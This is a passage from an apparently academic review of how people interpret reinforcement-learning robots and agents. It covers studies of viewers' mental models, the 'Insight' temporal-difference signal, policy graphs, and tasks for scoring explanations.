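The coding and the sample also have problems. One researcher did most of the coding. Colleagues reviewed the themes and a workshop of 26 people discussed the result, but nobody calculated inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent coders put the same statements in the same categories. Some categories look hard to separate, since "trial and error" appears both as a kind of undirected decision making and as a way of learning by exploring. The sample was 76% male, and Hilpert and colleagues point out that men and women are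 known to differ in how readily they attribute human traits to machines. The researchers found no major differences between parents and others, or between pet owners and others.

### Human-like thought

People still described the agent as a thinker when it was changed from an elf to a cone. Viewers said the two robots remembered, reasoned, planned and tested their limits. One viewer thought the robot had "split the room into four quadrants" and learned where the obstacles were in each. People explicitly attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning to a robot in only eight cases, although everyone had just read an introduction to the subject.

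Hilpert and colleagues conclude that people understand machines using the same framework they use to understand other people. The data fit this conclusion, but words such as "goal", "knowledge" and "decision" invite human-like answers, and reinforcement-learning researchers use similar language as shorthand. A viewer who says a robot "remembers" where the vases are may believe it has something like human memory, or may only mean that past collisions affect its current behaviour.

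The difference matters when it leads to different predictions. The cleaning robot's state doesn't include vases, but after enough accidents its table contains low values for moves that end in a broken vase. It is reasonable to summarize this by saying that the robot knows where the vases are, and the summary correctly predicts that the robot will avoid them. If someone moved a vase onto its usual route, though, the robot would drive straight into it, while a viewer who thought the robot could see the vase would expect it to steer round.

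One participant described a cleaning robot as "Calculating the right path where the dirt is", but the robot only looks up values in a table. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that designers could help people distinguish decisions based on experience from decisions based on expected outcomes. But this robot's decisions are based on both, because each value in its table is an expected outcome estimated from experience.

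### Three misreadings of learning

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues reexamined these answers for a misunderstanding that a signal from the robot might correct. They describe three recurring patterns in how people misjudged learning.

The first mistake is to read exploration as randomness or a lack of purpose. People wrote that the robot "didn't learn anything" or that it seemed to make its decisions randomly. The simulation in the same paper showed that an agent's value estimates can change a great deal before its performance improves, so this conclusion may be wrong just when the agent is learning most.

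People also overlooked gradual progress. They accepted that the robot was learning but thought the process was faulty, or they attributed a success to luck. One viewer saw the robot gain knowledge over three attempts, then thought the knowledge "vanishes" when the robot made another mistake.

Finally, some people thought the robot had the wrong priorities. One judged that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal" and that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. Hilpert and colleagues take such comments to mean that people underestimate what reinforcement learning can do.

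The paper illustrates each pattern with quotations but gives no counts, so it's unclear how many viewers "often" refers to. Some of the quoted remarks also aren't clearly wrong. Early in training, most of the cleaner's estimates are still close to zero and give it little basis for choosing between moves, so a viewer who calls its moves random is largely right, but would be wrong to conclude that it isn't learning. Likewise, "An accidental movement reached the goal" may accurately describe an early success.

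The videos may have encouraged the second misreading. Hilpert and colleagues saved a version of the cleaner every 500 attempts, so the videos skipped hundreds of attempts between one version and the next. Viewers who thought the runs were consecutive attempts would have badly misjudged the pace of learning. They would also have had little basis for deciding whether a failure was a setback or an occasional slip.

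The virtual dog experiment provides better evidence of this weakness. After each day of the game, Ho and colleagues asked people to rate the dog's ability and how much it had improved since the day before. They compared the ratings with the probability, set by the program, that the dog would choose the best move. The average correlation was 0.95 for ability but only 0.44 for improvement. In a repeat with 41 people and a longer game, the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. So people judged the dog's ability much more accurately than its rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues suggest that judging improvement may take more observations.

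The online experiment at first seems to show the opposite. Participants rated the robots' learning progress, and Hilpert and colleagues report that the average ratings mirrored the actual progress. Ratings rose over time for both robots, and participants correctly thought the cleaner was learning faster early on and the arm faster later. The ratings could have risen because participants expected robots to improve with training, but that would not explain why their view of which robot was learning faster changed.

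However, Hilpert and colleagues calculated "actual" progress from the rewards the robots collected, which depend on success that viewers can largely see, while the reanalysis concerns changes in the agent's estimates, which are hidden from viewers. People can follow a robot's performance quite accurately and still misjudge its learning if they treat performance as all there is to learning. The average of 34 people's judgments may also be accurate even when many of the individual judgments are not.

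### Rewards as messages

What people believe about a learner affects how they teach it. Ho and colleagues compared two ways a learner might treat feedback. It might try to collect as much reward as possible, as the agents in this literature do, or it might treat feedback as a message about which actions are correct and work out what the teacher wants. Feedback that teaches one kind of learner can mislead the other.

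In Ho and colleagues' task, a dog started in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid and had to go up twice and right twice to reach the house, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right. Suppose the owner gives praise worth 0.5 points for each step along the path and for leaving the garden, and a scolding worth −0.5 for each step onto a garden tile. The dog could go up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden, back to the start. It would be praised four times and scolded twice, for a net gain of 1 point. A dog that understood the praise as a message would go to the house, but one that wanted as much praise as possible would keep repeating the loop, which Ho and colleagues call a positive reward cycle.

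In one experiment, people saw every possible move on the grid, each made by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle, meaning a series of moves that ends where it began and earns a net positive reward. The loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20 points.

In three further experiments, each with 180 people, participants trained virtual dogs or children controlled by real learning algorithms. They taught the whole task to learners that interpreted feedback as messages. Reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but often collected praise there without going into the house. Their teachers had ten in-game days to notice this, but did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did.

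Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. There is strong evidence that people don't teach the way a reward-maximising learner requires, but the evidence for what they do instead is more mixed. In the experiment with isolated moves, 15 people gave feedback that closely matched the theory that rewards are messages. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way, which neither theory had predicted. Teachers who kept rewarding a dog that walked back and forth may have realised that something was wrong without knowing how to fix it.

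### How viewers would help

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed another question from the online experiment. After each clip, the same 34 people said how they would help the robot learn the task better if they could, which produced 204 answers. Hilpert and colleagues argue that teachers in earlier experiments had to adapt to the robot's flaws and to the kinds of feedback the system accepted, and that this created a "reactive mask" that hid how they would have preferred to teach.

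Without those limits, people suggested much more than rewards and corrections. Some wanted to coach the robot, for example by telling it to make smaller movements. Others thought like engineers and proposed new sensors or a better gripper. Some thought like designers and wanted fewer vases in the room. Others decided to leave the robot alone, either to let it explore or because it seemed to have mastered the task.

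Many viewers also wanted to give the robot information, such as a map of the room or the location of the dirt. Hilpert and colleagues think this shows that people assume a robot has an internal model of the world that it can add facts to. The cleaner has no such model, and its table can't store a map. But a viewer who wants to "give it the ability to map the room" may have correctly noticed this and be suggesting a redesign. The suggestion that a robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes" is easier to interpret, since both robots already did so. It seems to reflect a belief that the robot isn't learning, which the reanalysis also found. The two findings aren't independent, because they come from the same people watching the same clips.

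### From a vocabulary to a measure

The four themes classify what people infer, but they don't measure understanding, because the coding records what a statement is about, not whether it is true. "It has learned what furniture is" belongs under knowledge of the surroundings whether the robot in the clip is avoiding vases or still breaking them. If statements about knowledge become more common, viewers may be understanding the robot better, or they may only be attributing more knowledge to it. Apart from the ratings of learning progress, Hilpert and colleagues did not compare the inferences with how the robots actually worked.

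Researchers could have checked whether viewers' inferences about the cleaning robot were correct. Each clip shows saved versions of the robot, and each version has its own table of values. A researcher could ask viewers which squares the robot has learned to avoid, then check their answers against the table. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) made a related comparison, testing a computer model of an observer against data from people who watched agents move around a grid. Claims about how the robot makes decisions are harder to score, although the algorithm rules out some of them, such as the claim that the robot plans a path. Claims about its goals should be the easiest to score because the reward function is known exactly, but researchers would have to stop telling participants the goal before they watch the videos.

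## How can an explanation be checked against what observers infer?

Once researchers know what viewers misread about a robot, they can design an explanation to correct the misreading, such as a light that glows when the robot learns something. They then need to check three things.

- Faithfulness is whether the explanation matches the agent. The light should glow when the robot is learning and stay dark when it isn't.
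- Relevance is whether the explanation addresses something observers get wrong. An accurate battery gauge won't help a person who thinks the robot has stopped learning.
- Correction is whether the explanation moves observers' inferences towards the truth. A faithful and relevant light fails here if viewers take it for a low-battery warning.

### Before and after

To test whether an explanation corrects what viewers infer about a robot, researchers ask them questions about the robot, show them the explanation, ask again, and score both sets of answers against the robot's own records. They also need a comparison group that watches the same videos without the explanation, because people may improve just by watching for longer. Suppose the explanation is a light, and viewers can tell whether the robot is learning in 50% of clips before they have the light and 75% after. If the comparison group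 improves from 50% to 65%, the light accounts for only 10 of the 25 percentage points gained.

Some of the clips must show robots that have stopped learning. Otherwise, a light that convinces people that every robot is always learning would get a perfect score. Another group could see a light that flashes at random, to test whether people use the information in the signal or just respond to its presence.

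The questions after the explanation should also cover new situations, so that people can't answer from memory. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study that does this. All participants see the same demonstrations of a robot's behaviour, from which they learn, for example, how large the robot's penalty is for going through mud. The control group then predicts what the robot will do in an environment they haven't seen. Two other groups get different exercises, one based on explaining their own reasoning and the other on erroneous examples. Because the demonstrations are identical, researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the exercises.

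### The Insight signal

Hilpert and colleagues call their averaged temporal-difference error "Insight", and they set five criteria for signals of this kind.

- Relevance: it addresses a misunderstanding that researchers have found in observers.
- Interpretability: it corresponds to a concept people grasp intuitively, in this case the "Aha!" moment.
- Faithfulness: it reflects a mechanism the agent uses to evaluate its experience.
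- Scalability: it works over both short and long stretches of time.
- Generalizability: it uses standard parts of reinforcement learning, so designers can add it to other agents.

The interpretability criterion is the closest to correction but is less strict, because a signal can meet it by resembling something familiar, even if people draw the wrong conclusion from the resemblance.

The signal at step t is the average size of the last N errors:

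Insight_t = (1/N) Σ |δ_{t−i}|, summed over i = 1, …, N

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, and the vertical bars remove its sign. Hilpert and colleagues used N = 5. Suppose all the cleaning robot's estimates are still zero when it finds its first patch of dirt, worth 0.5 points. The error is 0.5 and the other four errors in the window are zero, so Insight is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. A first broken vase, worth −1, and a first arrival at the exit, worth +1, would each give an Insight of 0.2. Hilpert and colleagues removed the sign because they think a teacher needs to know how much the robot has learned, not whether the outcome was good.

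The five-step window was chosen by hand. A robot that moves continuously would need a longer one, and the best length is left to future studies of what people notice.

### What the simulation found

In each of five runs, the robot tried to clean its 8×8 grid 300 times, and Hilpert and colleagues averaged the results across runs. They looked at when the signal occurred, how it declined over training, and how it responded to different events.

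Early in training, the signal spiked immediately after every reward or penalty. Later, the robot settled on a route that collected all the rewards and avoided the vases. The signal then also appeared on plain floor, and its peak moved back from the exit towards the start as value spread along the route. The signal could be most useful at this stage, because a viewer who saw the robot repeating its route might conclude that it had finished learning when its estimates were still changing.

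After the reward rate levelled off, the signal faded in waves, with an occasional blip when the robot made a random move. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that teachers could use this fading to decide when to stop teaching. Once the signal fades, more teaching will add little if the robot is behaving well, but the teacher should step in if it is behaving badly.

Broken vases produced by far the highest average signal, and the signal at the vases stayed high until the end of training. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma" pattern, though they don't mean the word literally. The learning rule may provide a simpler explanation. With a learning rate of 0.1, each repetition of a move removes about a tenth of the remaining error, if we ignore changes in the value of what comes next. After 50 visits to a patch of dirt, an error of 0.5 shrinks to less than 0.003. The robot starts avoiding a vase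 after far fewer collisions, so the average for vases contains mostly early, large errors.

They also suggest that a teacher could trace a robot's avoidance of an empty corner to an old spike caused by an obstacle since removed. But the robot produces no errors in a corner it avoids, so the teacher would need a saved map of past signals.

Reading viewers' earlier comments addressed relevance and the simulation addressed faithfulness, but no teachers took part, so correction was not tested. The evidence on faithfulness is also weaker than it may seem. A signal defined as the average size of the error must rise after an unexpected reward and fall as the estimates settle, so these results mainly confirm that the formula behaves as expected in one small world.

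### A large error with nothing left to learn

A harder test would use a situation in which prediction errors don't lead to learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a one-step game in which a coin flip decides whether it receives +1 or −1. The average reward is zero, so an agent whose estimate starts at zero has nothing to learn, yet every reward differs from its estimate by about 1. Insight, averaged over the last five games, therefore stays near 1 indefinitely, which is five times the signal for the robot's first broken vase.

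The signal wouldn't reveal a wrong estimate either. If the agent estimated 0.5, a win would give an error of 0.5 and a loss an error of 1.5, so the average would still be 1. The average would be the same for any estimate between −1 and 1.

Squared errors do separate the two cases. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) splits the average squared error into two parts. One is the square of the average error in each state, which better estimates can reduce. The other is the variance of the error, which comes from randomness in what happens next. In the coin game, an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, while the correct estimate gives 0 + 1 = 1. Someone who saw only the total would still not know how much of it the agent could remove.

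Researchers who train agents already distrust large errors. Some training methods make an agent revisit the experiences with the largest errors most often. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) argues that an experience can keep a high error however often the agent revisits it, because the experience is noisy. It proposes ranking experiences by how much their error could still fall. A version of Insight built on this idea should stay low during the coin game. Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, derives a learning rule that largely ignores very large errors because they are probably noise. If an agent learned by this rule, Insight could peak when the agent was ignoring what had happened.

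The rewards in the cleaning world are fixed, so the simulation could not expose this problem. It is more likely to arise with a physical robot whose wheels slip and whose sensors are noisy.

### Emotional cues and over-trust

Hilpert and colleagues worry that when a robot's signal resembles an emotion, users might think the robot is more sentient or more capable than it is, and rely on it too heavily. A designer could also use signals that mimic distress or satisfaction to get more feedback from teachers. People from different cultures, or neurodiverse people, may interpret an "Aha!" differently.

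The robot's expressions are meant to guard against over-trust by being faithful, which means they come from real changes in the robot's estimates. This rules out invented emotions, but it does less to prevent over-trust, because users see the expression and not the formula behind it. A bar on a screen and a delighted face can both represent a value of 0.2, but the face encourages users to infer much more.

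An earlier experiment gives some reason for concern. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020), 23 people taught the humanoid robot iCub to point at balls in the right order, giving feedback with a joystick. In one session the robot only pointed, while in the other its facial expression depended on the temporal-difference error, it hesitated when uncertain, and it looked at a ball before pointing to it. People gave feedback earlier in the expressive session and rated the robot as more likeable and more capable of feeling joy and pleasure.

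Matarese and Sciutti conclude that showing the robot's internal state through emotion is enough to make it transparent. But they didn't test whether people understood the robot's learning any better, and they credit the robot's gaze for the earlier feedback. The gaze showed the robot's next action, not how much it had learned. The clearest effect of the whole session was that people attributed more feelings to the robot.

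A robot can also reveal what it has learned without displaying emotion. In Huang, Huang and colleagues' *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), the robot indicates its estimate of the correct next action. In two user studies, one with a virtual character and one with a robot that used its gaze, this feedback could improve both the teaching and the teachers' understanding of the robot's abilities. A teacher can immediately compare this signal with the right action, whereas Insight gives the size of a change but not its content.

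### Measuring the mismatch

Other researchers have tried to measure the gap between a person's mental model and the robot. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had people teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to Sudoku, with tokens that vary in shape, colour and size. In each lesson the teacher shows the robot three tokens. Three different shapes teach it the concept "unique shapes", and three blue tokens teach it "blue". The teacher also writes down the purpose of the lesson in up to ten words, which the robot never sees. A language model translates these words into concepts, and the mismatch score for the lesson is

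S = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

A score of 0 means that everything the robot learned was intended, and 1 means that none of it was. If the robot learns nothing, the score is set to 1.

One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the formula. The teacher intends to teach "different shapes and colors" but shows only two different shapes, so the robot learns only "unique colors". The paper gives a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. Getting 0.5 requires dividing by the number of intended concepts. As printed, the formula leaves out a failed part of a lesson whenever another part succeeds.

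Richter and colleagues divided 150 people into three equal groups. One received feedback based on the mismatch score, another was told only whether the robot had been taught anything, and the third received neither. After up to 25 lessons, the groups' average teaching scores were 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 out of 13, in that order. The advantage of mismatch feedback over the simpler feedback was barely significant in a one-sided test. Participants also rated whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, and the group averages were 2.06, 2.24 and 2.28 out of 5.

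Richter and colleagues take the better teaching as evidence of better understanding, though they acknowledge finding no improvement in explicit understanding. Teachers may have learned to drop strategies that earned bad feedback without learning why those strategies failed. The researchers had fixed the robot's learning rules in advance, so they could easily have tested understanding directly by showing people three tokens and asking what the robot would learn from them.

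The score also can't detect some false beliefs. A teacher who wrongly thinks the robot reads the text box might write "blue" and show three blue tokens. The robot learns "blue", and the mismatch score is a perfect 0. To discourage this confusion, Richter and colleagues had a separate "supervisor" deliver the feedback, but the score would not show whether that worked.

In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) directly questioned users of a robot that patrolled a care centre and alerted nursing staff to events such as a patient's fall. The 31 participants answered multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after it reports a closed door. Nineteen of them answered both before and after a hands-on tutorial. Average accuracy rose from 13% to 42% on features the tutorial explained. On features it left out, accuracy went from 24% to 30%, which was not statistically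 significant.

The study had no group without a tutorial, but the questions about unexplained features partly make up for this. If people had only become better at answering questionnaires, they should have improved on questions about both explained and unexplained features. But the evidence for the explained features is narrow, because it comes from two questions that, as printed, are both about what happens when someone presses the same button in the robot's phone app.

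### Attributing intentions from behaviour

Intention-aware policy graphs compare an observer's guess about what an agent wants with a record of the agent's behaviour, whereas the explanations so far start with the robot and end with the observer. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method, and *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025) is a shorter version.

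To build a policy graph, a researcher first describes each state in simple terms, such as "battery low, near charger". The researcher then watches many runs and counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, and which state follows. These frequencies form the graph. The method requires no access to the agent's code or reward function.

The observer then proposes a desire d, which consists of a set of states and an action the agent is supposed to want to take in them, such as docking when the battery is low and the charger is near. The agent's intention in state s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

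I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could take the desired action. Suppose a cleaning robot docks 90% of the time when it is beside its charger, and otherwise the run ends. From the hallway it reaches the charger 80% of the time, so its intention to dock when in the hallway is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. From the other rooms it reaches the hallway 25% of the time, so its intention to dock when in those rooms is 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18.

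The observer also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which they will say that the agent intends something. "Interpretability" is then the share of time for which the method attributes an intention, and "reliability" is the average probability that the agent will fulfil it. In this constructed example, the robot spends 70% of its time in the rooms, 20% in the hallway and 10% beside the charger, which gives the following scores.

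| Commitment threshold | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 90% |

With a low threshold, the method produces an explanation for everything the robot does, but most of the explanations are wrong. This interpretability score measures how often the method produces an explanation, not whether anyone understands it.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They proposed three kinds of desire: to start a pot, to add onions to it, and to serve. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and its average chance of fulfilling that intention was 91%. In another kitchen, they could attribute an intention to agents that specialised in serving soup only about 15% of the time, because these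 agents seemed idle for most of the game.

The method can correct an observer's natural guess. An agent that holds a dish in front of a finished pot looks as if it is about to serve soup. The graph gave one agent in this position only a 50.5% probability of doing so, because the agent often left the job to a partner who might also be fetching a dish. Gaps in the explanations were also useful. In one run, the method attributed no intention to an agent for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that the agent was waiting for its partner to pass a dish over the counter.

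However, a high reliability score doesn't show that the agent is trying to do anything. An agent that acted at random also scored well on reliability in the fewer than 0.1% of cases where random moves from its position would probably fulfil a desire. Montese (2026) explains in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that this happens because the intention value combines how strongly the agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. Montese proposes comparing it with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could achieve if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. A robot that scores 0.72 is doing nearly all it can if the hallway is often blocked and the best possible value is 0.75, but it often has other priorities if the best possible value is 1.

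Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also checked faithfulness by building a copy of each agent that chose its actions using the graph's probabilities. In one kitchen, the original agent averaged 108 points, but its copy scored zero when the graph used the simplest description of the game. The copy matched the original once the description included the partner's position. Yet the interpretability and reliability scores hardly differed between the descriptions, so good scores don't guarantee that the graph captures what the agent needs to know to act. The researchers didn't study human users, so correction is untested here too.

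### Agreement and accuracy

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that people who explain an agent by imagining what a human would do risk deceiving themselves. Explanations in human terms are easy to accept, which can make a false belief harder to notice.

For example, one viewer of the cleaning robot thought that avoiding furniture was a primary goal. Insight is highest when the robot breaks a vase, so displaying insight as an emotion would seem to confirm this view. The viewer might then expect the robot to keep well away from vases, even if that meant a longer route. But the robot loses points only for breaking a vase, and Q-learning calculates each value as if the robot will choose the best available move next. The robot therefore gains nothing by leaving a safety margin, and its preferred route may pass right beside a vase. Researchers who asked this viewer only whether the signal made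 sense would record a success, but they could discover the error by asking the viewer to draw the robot's next route.

False beliefs can also persist despite long experience. In the five weeks after the tutorial, care-centre staff who spent more hours logged in to the robot's app tended to give less accurate answers about features they had no way of learning about (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues think the robot worked differently from what staff intuitively expected, and that they saw nothing that would correct those expectations. The 67 questionnaires behind this correlation are not independent, because the same people answered repeatedly.

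True statements can lead a reader to a false conclusion. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a kitchen. In 30% of games A cooks while B washes up, in another 30% A cooks while B serves, and in the remaining 40% B cooks while A washes up. Cooking is the most common job for each agent, but they never cook at the same time. A viewer who saw each agent's most common job side by side could easily conclude that they usually cook together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes this problem in policy graphs that show each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately. In its user study, people answered questions about coordination more accurately when they had a summary that showed which agents did which tasks and the rules for the order of the tasks.

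## Which tasks show whether a user understands an agent?

Drawing the cleaning robot's next route is an objective task, because a researcher can mark the answer right or wrong. Gyevnar and Towers collected tasks of this kind for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some suit developers debugging an agent, and others people who work alongside one. Their running example is a small grid world in which farmers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the farmers. The agent controls one of the soldiers.

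### Actions, goals and sub-goals

In next-action prediction, the participant sees one moment of the game, usually with an explanation, and picks the soldier's next move from a list such as north, south, east, west or attack. The correct answer is the move the agent would make, even if another move would be better. If there are too many possible actions, the researcher can list only some of them. In harder versions, the participant predicts the next several actions, or the action the agent rates worst.

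Asking participants to predict the agent's next action is easy to set up, since the researcher only has to run the policy on a set of states. The task shows whether a person can follow single decisions. It can't fairly test an explanation that mentions the next action, such as "the soldier is going north to protect the villager", because participants could copy the answer from it.

One way to avoid this is to remove the explanation before the test, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), an early study of classifiers, did. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), the 2020 paper's participants studied 16 examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output on new examples without explanations. Such a test is fair to explanations that reveal the answer in the practice examples, but it is harder because people have to remember what they learned and apply it to new examples.

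In goal prediction, participants identify the agent's overall aim. The researcher trains several versions of the soldier, each with a different reward function, and describes each goal in plain words. One version might protect the villager, another might only kill skeletons, and a third might try to die as soon as possible. Participants watch one version and choose its goal from the list. The correct answer is the goal the researcher trained it to pursue. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) used this task with 100 people.

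Asking people to identify an agent's goal is pointless if the explanation states the goal, and less informative if the explanation comes close to stating it. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out the priorities of simulated drivers and of agents that played the maze game Pacman. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Some participants saw bar charts that split the agent's expected reward by source. The charts helped people identify the priorities, but a person can read a tall "right-hand lane" bar without understanding much about the driver. In the Pacman experiment, the researchers also used the agents' Q-values, which the charts displayed, to decide what the correct priorities were,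 so the answers and the explanation came partly from the same numbers.

Sub-goal prediction falls between the other two. Participants say what the soldier is trying to do over the next few moves, such as cross the nearest bridge or go to the skeletons' cave. Researchers can test more kinds of explanation this way, including those that mention the next action or the final goal, but not those that name the sub-goal. The answers are hard to mark. Without an objective way to establish an agent's sub-goal, researchers may have to label the states by hand, and a participant who misreads the agent in the same way as the labeller will be marked correct. Researchers could instead use the policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, and treat the desire that the agent is most likely to fulfil from its current state as the correct answer. This would at least tie the answer to the agent's recorded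 behaviour.

### Changes to the situation

In Gyevnar and Towers's next task, the participant sees a state and the agent's action, and has to find a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. They can choose from a list of changes or edit the map themselves. In the grid world, for example, moving the villager three tiles closer to the soldier gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton.

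The researcher marks an answer by running the policy on the altered state. This is quick if any successful change counts, but if participants have to find the smallest change, the researcher must search many alternatives to check that nothing smaller would work. The task tests whether people know which features of a situation a decision depends on. It can't fairly test counterfactual explanations, because they give participants an answer by showing a changed situation in which the agent would act differently.

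Researchers can also make the change themselves and ask people to predict what the agent will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual simulation" for this version, in which people first see the original input, the output and an explanation. In a similar study from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants saw a map on which a simulated search-and-rescue team failed a task, with an explanation of which conditions had not been met. They then predicted the team's behaviour on a second map. This method can test a counterfactual explanation if the second situation differs from the one the explanation describes.

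### Time and teamwork

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take to answer, which is meant to show how much mental effort an explanation demands. This measure is noisy because someone who answers quickly may have understood immediately or just guessed. Explanations also take time to read, so a group that has one may be slower even if it finds the question easier. However, an explanation that reveals the answer to the question will make people faster.

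When a person and an agent work together, researchers can measure the team's score. In the grid world, a participant controls the villager, the soldier announces that it is about to cross the bridge, and the participant decides where to farm. The score shows whether people can use what they know about the agent, but a team can also do well when the participant doesn't understand the agent, for instance if the soldier can protect a villager who ignores it. Instructions are also hard to test fairly, because if the soldier tells the villager where to stand, the score will rise even if the participant doesn't know why to stand there.

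Conflict between team members is a more specific measure. Researchers count how often the person and the agent block each other, attempt the same job or fail to communicate accurately. Fewer conflicts suggest that people can anticipate the agent well enough to coordinate with it. But Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that conflicts are difficult to measure. People can also avoid many conflicts by keeping out of the agent's way. Announcing the agent's moves in advance would also prevent collisions without teaching people to predict the agent themselves.

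Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used a task score to test explanations of chess moves. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles with an agent's advice and then solved up to five alone. Each puzzle required two correct moves. The score was 1 divided by the geometric mean of the number of moves a person made and the seconds they took. It therefore doesn't distinguish a careful solver who takes two moves and 50 seconds from a hasty one who makes two mistakes and finishes in four moves and 25 seconds. Both score 1/√(2 × 50) = 1/√(4 × 25) = 0.1.

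### Explanation utility and chance

To score an explanation, as with the light on the cleaning robot, researchers have to subtract what people can do without it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the difference explanation utility:

explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict 75% of an agent's actions with an explanation and 70% without it, the explanation's utility is 0.05. Both sets of predictions should be about cases they haven't seen before. Barez and colleagues define debugging utility similarly, as the share of errors people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without one. This adds a task to Gyevnar and Towers's list, whose debugging tasks don't include repairing an agent.

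Raw accuracy also depends on how easy it is to guess. A chance-corrected score accounts for this:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand audiovisual art, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options. If every option is equally likely to be right, chance is 1 divided by the number of options. An accuracy of 50% with two options gives a score of (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0, which is no better than guessing. With four options, the same accuracy gives (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

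| Raw accuracy | Two options | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

A perfect record always scores 1, and a record worse than guessing scores below 0. A clearly negative score suggests that people have a mistaken mental model rather than none. For tests that mix question types, *AusClinBench* (2026), which examines language models on Australian clinical policy, corrects for guessing on each question separately and then averages the results.

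Subtracting one corrected score from another on the same test cancels chance out of the numerator and leaves the explanation utility divided by (1 − chance). A gain of 10 percentage points becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.13 with four. The correction never changes which group did better on a given test, so it is mainly useful for comparing results across tests.

The correction for guessing assumes that people who know nothing choose every option equally often. Suppose a cleaning robot moves right from 60% of the squares in a test with four options. A viewer who answers "right" every time would get a corrected score of 0.47 without learning anything about how the robot chooses its moves.

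### Studies with game-playing agents

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three agents to play Pacman, a game in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them for extra points. One agent learned from the ordinary game score, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

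The 133 participants watched short video summaries of the agents. Some summaries showed randomly selected moments, so they mostly contained common situations. Others showed moments when the agent's choice mattered most, which the researchers identified by a large gap between its highest and second-highest Q-values. Half of each kind came with saliency maps, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. This made four groups of 33 or 34 people.

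In one task, participants chose up to three of six objects they thought were most important to an agent's strategy. For the power-pill agent, they gained a point for choosing power pills or Pacman and lost a point for each other object, so a random choice would lose a third of a point on average. Without saliency maps, people who saw important moments averaged 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for those who saw common ones. With saliency maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73. The maps made no significant difference.

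Participants also chose which agent in each pair they would want to play for them, with a bonus for picking the one that scored more points in the game. Without saliency maps, those who saw important moments averaged 2.1 correct choices out of 3, and those who saw common moments averaged 1.63. Since each choice had two options, the chance-corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.09, where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

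The study had no group without a summary, so it didn't measure how much either kind of summary helped compared with none. But the summaries of common moments are a reasonable baseline, because they resemble what someone would see by watching the agent play for a while. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that selecting important moments helps people understand an agent, and little evidence that saliency maps do.

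*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations on a similar set of agents. Its method alters an image of the game so that the agent should choose a different action. If the agent takes a detour but would go straight in an altered image without a ghost, the viewer can infer that it was avoiding the ghost. A control group of 30 people saw five game states and the agent's action in each. Two other groups also saw counterfactual images, from either an older method (28 people) or the new one (23 people).

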